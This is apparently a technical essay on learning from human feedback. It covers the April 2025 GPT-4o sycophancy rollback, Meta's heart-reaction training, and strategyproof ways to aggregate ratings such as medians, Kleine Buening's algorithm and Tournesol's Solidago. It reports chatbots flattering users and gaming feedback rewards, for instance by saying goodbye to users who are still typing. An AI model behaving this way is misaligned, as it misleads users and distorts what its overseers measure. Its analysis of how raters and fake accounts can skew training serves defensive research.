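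They want models of raters to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may check a medical system's output more carefully than most people check a phone assistant's. Raters also learn about the system as they use it, and their energy and motivation change. The experiments with the dog and the robot clips support this last point, since in both, a person's judgement of an action depended on more than the action.

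The paper proposes research questions rather than a finished method, and it acknowledges that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. Simple models are popular because they are tractable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports a theoretical argument for the Boltzmann model, based on the principle of choosing the model that assumes the least beyond what is known.

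A model that allows for more explanations of a rating also needs more detailed data to tell them apart. If a person rates an answer once and gives it 2 out of 5, the answer may be poor, the person may be strict, or the person may be tired. A model with a separate parameter for each explanation can fit that rating with endless combinations of values. Repeated items, several raters per answer and a record of when each rating arrived would help to distinguish the explanations. Lindner and El-Assady report that earlier attempts to learn people's biases from data had mixed results.

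### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

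OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account later that week, it described the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal that is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The update also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they did harm in combination. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

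OpenAI considered the thumbs data a likely contributor to the flattery, even though a thumbs rating can't be extreme. But neither account gives the weight of the thumbs signal or compares the update with a version trained without it, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, or whether they would have caused it alone.

OpenAI's tests before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In a small test with users, it looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people reward agreeable answers, a more agreeable model scores better both in training and in this test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

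Users may also fail to notice sycophancy, and so not mark it down in their ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. The vast majority could not tell the chatbots' styles apart, and participants rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability.

OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, weighting long-term satisfaction heavily. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give expert judgement more weight. None of these measures limits ratings more tightly.

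### Experiments with users' reactions

An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of how training on a two-valued reaction affects a chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart, then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

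| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts came from users, while the helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on expert judgements. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues trace this to the training data, where people often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training therefore rewarded farewells as if people liked them.

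A message without a heart counted as a 0, although most users never react to messages they like. Users also rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model penalised some correct refusals. Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to offset this.

The signal did contain information. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted and actual rates of hearts correlated at 0.95. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later, though this does not show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

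Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions and decided not to use them directly as a reward. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained to predict their reactions scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied with the type of conversation, so the model could predict reactions from the topic instead of the answer. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages.

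Nie and colleagues therefore used paid raters' comparisons as the main reward and used predictions of user reactions only to help select training examples. The main reward was unreliable too. For the twelfth version of their chatbot, a reward model based on user traffic predicted a win rate of 70.7%, but engagement fell when real users tried it. The team then set a 65% ceiling on predicted win rates and treated higher figures as a warning. Because their goal was engagement, even an accurate reward would have measured how much people chatted, not whether chatting was good for them.

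*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of one immediate reaction. This makes it easier to see when training increases one behaviour while reducing others.

Written feedback can be more useful than a reaction because it may state what went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, gave models flawed answers to revise, with and without a user's complaint. In real conversations, a large model resolved 89% of the complaints when it could read them and 70% when it couldn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided whether each revision had worked, and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (κ = 0.24). In a second test, with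 deliberately inserted errors, agreement was much better (κ = 0.81), and complaints again helped both models.

Evaluations can miss this benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked an AI judge which revision was better overall in real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

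Many complaints also reflected hidden context. A model that screened the negative feedback classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given an accurate correction, but training on it could teach the chatbot to give everyone vegan recipes.

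## How raters can exploit a bounded scale

Some people give a wrong rating on purpose. Strategic feedback means reporting something other than one's opinion in order to move the outcome. Suppose nine ratings of an answer average 0.2, and a tenth rater thinks the answer deserves 0.4 and wants the average to be 0.4. An honest rating gives

(9 × 0.2 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.22

On a scale from −1 to 1, the rater can report 1 and get 0.28. On a scale from −5 to 5, the rater can report 2.2 and get exactly 0.4. The tighter bound limits the damage, but the rater gains by exaggerating on either scale.

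Paid raters respond to incentives. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that, to get better-paid tasks, many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk claimed experience or devices they didn't have. Most of the theory below instead concerns raters who care how the system behaves. A separate line of research covers feedback from attackers who want to damage the system.

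### How far raters can move an average

If n ratings lie between −H_max and H_max, changing one of them from one end of the scale to the other moves the average by

2H_max / n

With ten raters, one rater can move the average by up to 0.2 on the narrow scale and 1 on the wide one. If m raters coordinate, they can move it m times as far.

If m fake accounts all add ratings of H_max to N honest ratings that average μ, the average rises by m(H_max − μ)/(N + m). Raising the average of 1,000 honest ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 takes 334 fake accounts on the narrow scale and 44 on the wide one. The bound limits how much each account can shift the average, so it gives little protection if one person can open hundreds of accounts.

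Honest raters may start exaggerating too, once they see others do it. Suppose ten raters' opinions are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and each wants the average to match their own opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1, they stop changing their reports when the four lowest report −1 and the other six report 1. The average is then 0.2, which is what the rater whose opinion is 0.2 wants, and none of the others can move it closer to their own opinion.

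The honest average was 0.22, so the exaggerations nearly cancel out, but they might not if only some raters exaggerated. The variance rises from 0.05 to 0.96, almost the maximum for this scale, so anyone inspecting the data would conclude that the raters strongly disagreed.

### Why the median removes the incentive

Now suppose the company uses the median of the same ten opinions, taking the lower of the two middle values, which is 0.2. A rater whose opinion is 0.4 can report 1, but the rating was already above the median, so nothing changes. Reporting a number below 0.2 would pull the median down, away from what the rater wants. Similarly, raters below the median can only leave it unchanged or push it up, away from what they want, so nobody gains by lying.

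Taking the lower middle value matters because the usual convention for an even number of ratings, averaging the two middle ones, can be exploited. The average here is 0.25, so the rater whose opinion is 0.2 could report 0.1 and bring the result to exactly 0.2.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when opinions lie on a line and each person prefers outcomes nearer their own, a condition called single-peakedness. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for their favourite point. He proved that if such a rule is strategyproof and efficient and treats people equally, it is the median of their ballots and a smaller number of fixed ballots. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these fixed ballots phantom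 voters.

Adding one fixed ballot of −1 to the ten ratings makes the median the lower of the two middle ratings. Adding nine makes it the lowest rating, so a single low rating is enough to keep the score down, which might suit a safety rating. The score at which exaggerating raters reach a standstill is also a median of this kind, taken over their true opinions and nine fixed ballots at −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 0.8.

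Fake accounts can still move a median, but the size of their ratings matters much less than it does for an average. If 50 of them join 1,000 honest raters and give the maximum rating, the median moves to the 52.5th percentile of the honest ratings. If the honest ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median rises by about 0.03. On the scale from −5 to 5, the same accounts would raise an average from 0.2 to 0.43.

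However, the median does not reflect how strongly people feel. In the university-advice example, the median value of mentioning the grant is −1, although the average is +3.2. Robust mean estimators such as the median of means are designed to stay closer to the average, but their guarantees concern noisy data and do not ensure that honesty is a rater's best choice.

### Several qualities at once

A chatbot's behaviour has many qualities, so opinions about it rarely lie on one line. Moulin described extending his result to two dimensions as difficult. The obvious extension is to take a separate median for each quality. According to *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), Kim and Roush showed in 1984 that in two dimensions, the only strategyproof rules that are continuous and treat everyone equally are these separate medians, which may include fixed ballots.

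Taking the median weight for each quality separately can give a result that nobody likes. If three raters each put all their weight on a different quality, such as accuracy, brevity or warmth, the median weight for every quality is zero. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the three opinions, gives each quality a third of the weight, but it protects less well against raters who lie.

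Taking the median of each weight separately also stops being strategyproof when the available answers force a trade-off. Suppose answer A scores ½ for accuracy and ½ for brevity, while answer B scores ¾ for accuracy and 0 for brevity. The system multiplies each score by the raters' median weight for that quality, adds the results, and picks the answer with the higher total.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity |
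|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Rater 1 slightly prefers B, valuing it at 0.75 and A at 0.7. With the median weights, A wins by 0.45 to 0.375. Reporting an even higher weight on accuracy would not help rater 1, because the median would stay at 0.5. But if rater 1 claims not to care about brevity, the median weight on brevity falls to 0 and B wins by 0.375 to 0.25. All the weights, including the false one, lie between 0 and 1.

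### Lying in comparisons

A rater choosing between two answers can't exaggerate how much they prefer one, but they can lie about which one they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which can give raters a reason to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats data collection as a design problem in which raters become strategic once they understand the rule.

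In the earlier example with three answers, a majority of 60% preferred A to B and B to C, while the other 40% ranked them B, C, A. B won with a Borda count of 70%, against 60% for A. The majority can make A win by falsely saying that C is better than B. If they all do this, B's count falls to 40% and C's rises only to 50%, while A's stays at 60%. A also wins if only some of the majority lie, as long as they are more than a third of it.

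*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses such lies in a model with k raters, who each judge n pairs of answers that someone else has chosen. A rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. Raters' judgements follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their true weights if they are honest and false weights if they are strategic. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

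A single lying rater can make an existing method almost useless. In an example with illustrative numbers, ten raters each value answer A at about 0.1 and B at nothing, while an eleventh values B at 0.01 and A at nothing. The eleventh rater pretends to care intensely about some feature of B that interests nobody, such as its footnotes. If the largest permitted weight is 1, B then appears to be worth slightly more than A's total of about 1. The method picks B, and the total benefit falls from about 1 to 0.01. The false weight is within the limit, and because the honest raters use only a tenth of the permitted range, one person can outweigh all ten.

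### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof algorithm can get as little as 1/k of the best attainable reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By this theorem, if people may have any preferences, a strategyproof rule without randomness either always follows one particular person or only chooses between two fixed outcomes.

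Suppose the first of ten raters values A at 1 and B at 0.99, and the other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. A rule that always follows the first rater picks A, which has a total value of about 1, although B's total is 9.99. Following a random rater would do better here, but the theorem covers random rules too. If each rater has a different favourite that the others value at almost nothing, and all ten share a second choice they like almost as much as their favourites, following a random rater gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives nearly 10.

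To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This rules out the trade-off between accuracy and brevity above. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's choices alone, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within the margins.
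3. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

If every weight were known exactly, the best policy would raise each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and lower it to its minimum when the median is negative. Only the sign would matter, so exaggerating would gain nothing. In practice, estimation errors can flip a sign, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that a rater can gain is a constant times

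κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that training could choose. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from the rater.

If everyone is honest, the policy falls short of the best average reward by at most

c₁ · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c₂ · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of raters, k. Ignoring the logarithm, if k doubles, each rater must judge four times as many pairs to keep this term the same, so the total number of judgements rises eightfold. c₂ also contains the factor exponential in the reward range that appears in other proofs about comparisons.

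The first term is the error from using a median instead of a mean. The proof that it shrinks as more raters join relies on a lemma that the median approaches the mean for any distribution without heavy tails. This is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. The values in the grant example are skewed, so with many raters the median stays at −1 while the mean approaches +3.2. The algorithm would then minimise a feature that benefits people on average.

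### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid the theorem's conclusion by considering only questions with two possible answers. They also assume that people report their weights directly, which removes the estimation errors. For each question, their rule uses only which answer each person prefers, and a vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. They prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof and follows the raters' wishes when they all agree.

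One such rule picks a random person for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this general type if raters choose without noise and the mix of questions after training is the same as during it. The Borda example is consistent with this result because the company there picks the single best of three answers, so a vote about B and C can decide whether A wins. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the system chooses between two answers at random, using the fitted probabilities, so a rater gains nothing by lying about B and C.

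Following a random user ignores how strong people's preferences are. In the grant example, it would mean mentioning the grant only 20% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from this rule has no limit in the worst case.

They then calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found it was limited in all four. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how much they cared. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, the random rule, ordinary RLHF and even the policy with the highest total benefit each left some people worse off than if a coin toss had chosen the answers. These calculations measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule, but they don't test whether people lie less under it.

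### When someone can check the answer later

Hao and Duan study raters who want influence over future decisions. The raters judge statements that someone can verify later, such as whether a road was congested at 5:20 p.m. Each rater reports a probability, and the platform averages the reports, giving more weight to raters with better records.

A carelessly designed scoring rule can reward exaggeration. In one example, a rater reports the probability of congestion, and the truth is 1 if congestion occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The rater receives a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is only within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 0.6, but 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

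Their mechanism instead reduces a rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of the report. If the rater believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.24, and reporting 0.8 gives 0.28. They prove that honesty is the best strategy over the whole period. With N raters and T rounds, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(T · ln(N)/2). For 50 raters and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.04 per round.

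The median does badly in this setting because it doesn't account for which raters have been reliable. If one rater is always right and nine always report 0.5, the median is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 in every round.

Nobody can verify later whether an answer was tactful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes, called peer prediction, that can encourage honest reports even when there is no truth to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

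### Limiting influence instead of ratings

A platform can also limit how far each person can move the result, whatever number they report. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has done this since September 2023 with a system called Solidago. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 10,000 users have made over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos.

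Users say which of two videos they would recommend more widely, and how strongly, on a scale from −10 to 10. Solidago turns each user's comparisons into scores for the videos and adjusts these to a common scale. Although the comparisons are bounded, Hoang and colleagues found many adjusted scores more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Those scores would heavily influence a plain average.

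Solidago instead adapts a method from *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022). In its simplest form, a video's overall score is the number m that minimises

m² / (2L) + Σ w · |m − x|

where x is a user's score for the video and w is that user's voting right. The second part alone would give a weighted median. The first part pulls the result towards zero, and adding or removing a user with a voting right of 1 can change it by at most L. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, which is about 10 points near the middle of the displayed scale from −100 to 100. Making a high score even higher has no effect, because m depends only on which scores are above it and which are below.

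The pull towards zero makes the result less accurate when few people vote. If five users with full voting rights all give a video a score of 2, the formula returns 0.5, and it takes 20 such users for it to return 2. In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found that a small L protected better against dishonest users, while a larger L gave more accurate scores when most users were honest.

To limit fake accounts, Tournesol trusts users whose email addresses come from domains where creating many accounts is hard. Other users gain trust when trusted people vouch for them. No user's trust can exceed 1, and one person's vouches can add at most four times that person's own trust to the network. Untrusted accounts can still vote, but Solidago caps their combined voting rights on each video at 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. If that total is 30, 1,000 fake accounts share voting rights of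 at most 5, so their votes can shift the score by no more than 0.5. Fake accounts still dilute the votes of real users who have no trust yet.

Federated training needs similar protection because the server receives parameter changes instead of ratings. Fan and colleagues analyse only plain averaging for FedRLHF, and their limit on ratings would not stop a client from multiplying its parameter change by 1,000 before sending it. If nine clients send 0.01 for some parameter and one sends 10, the average is about 1, but the median is 0.01. Other federated systems therefore take the median of each parameter's changes.

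Taking the median can also shut out a minority. If three of ten clients send a change of 1 because their users speak another language, and the other seven send 0, the median is 0 and the model learns nothing from the three. If the server instead capped the size of each change and then averaged them, the three would keep some influence, but clients could again gain by exaggerating up to the cap.
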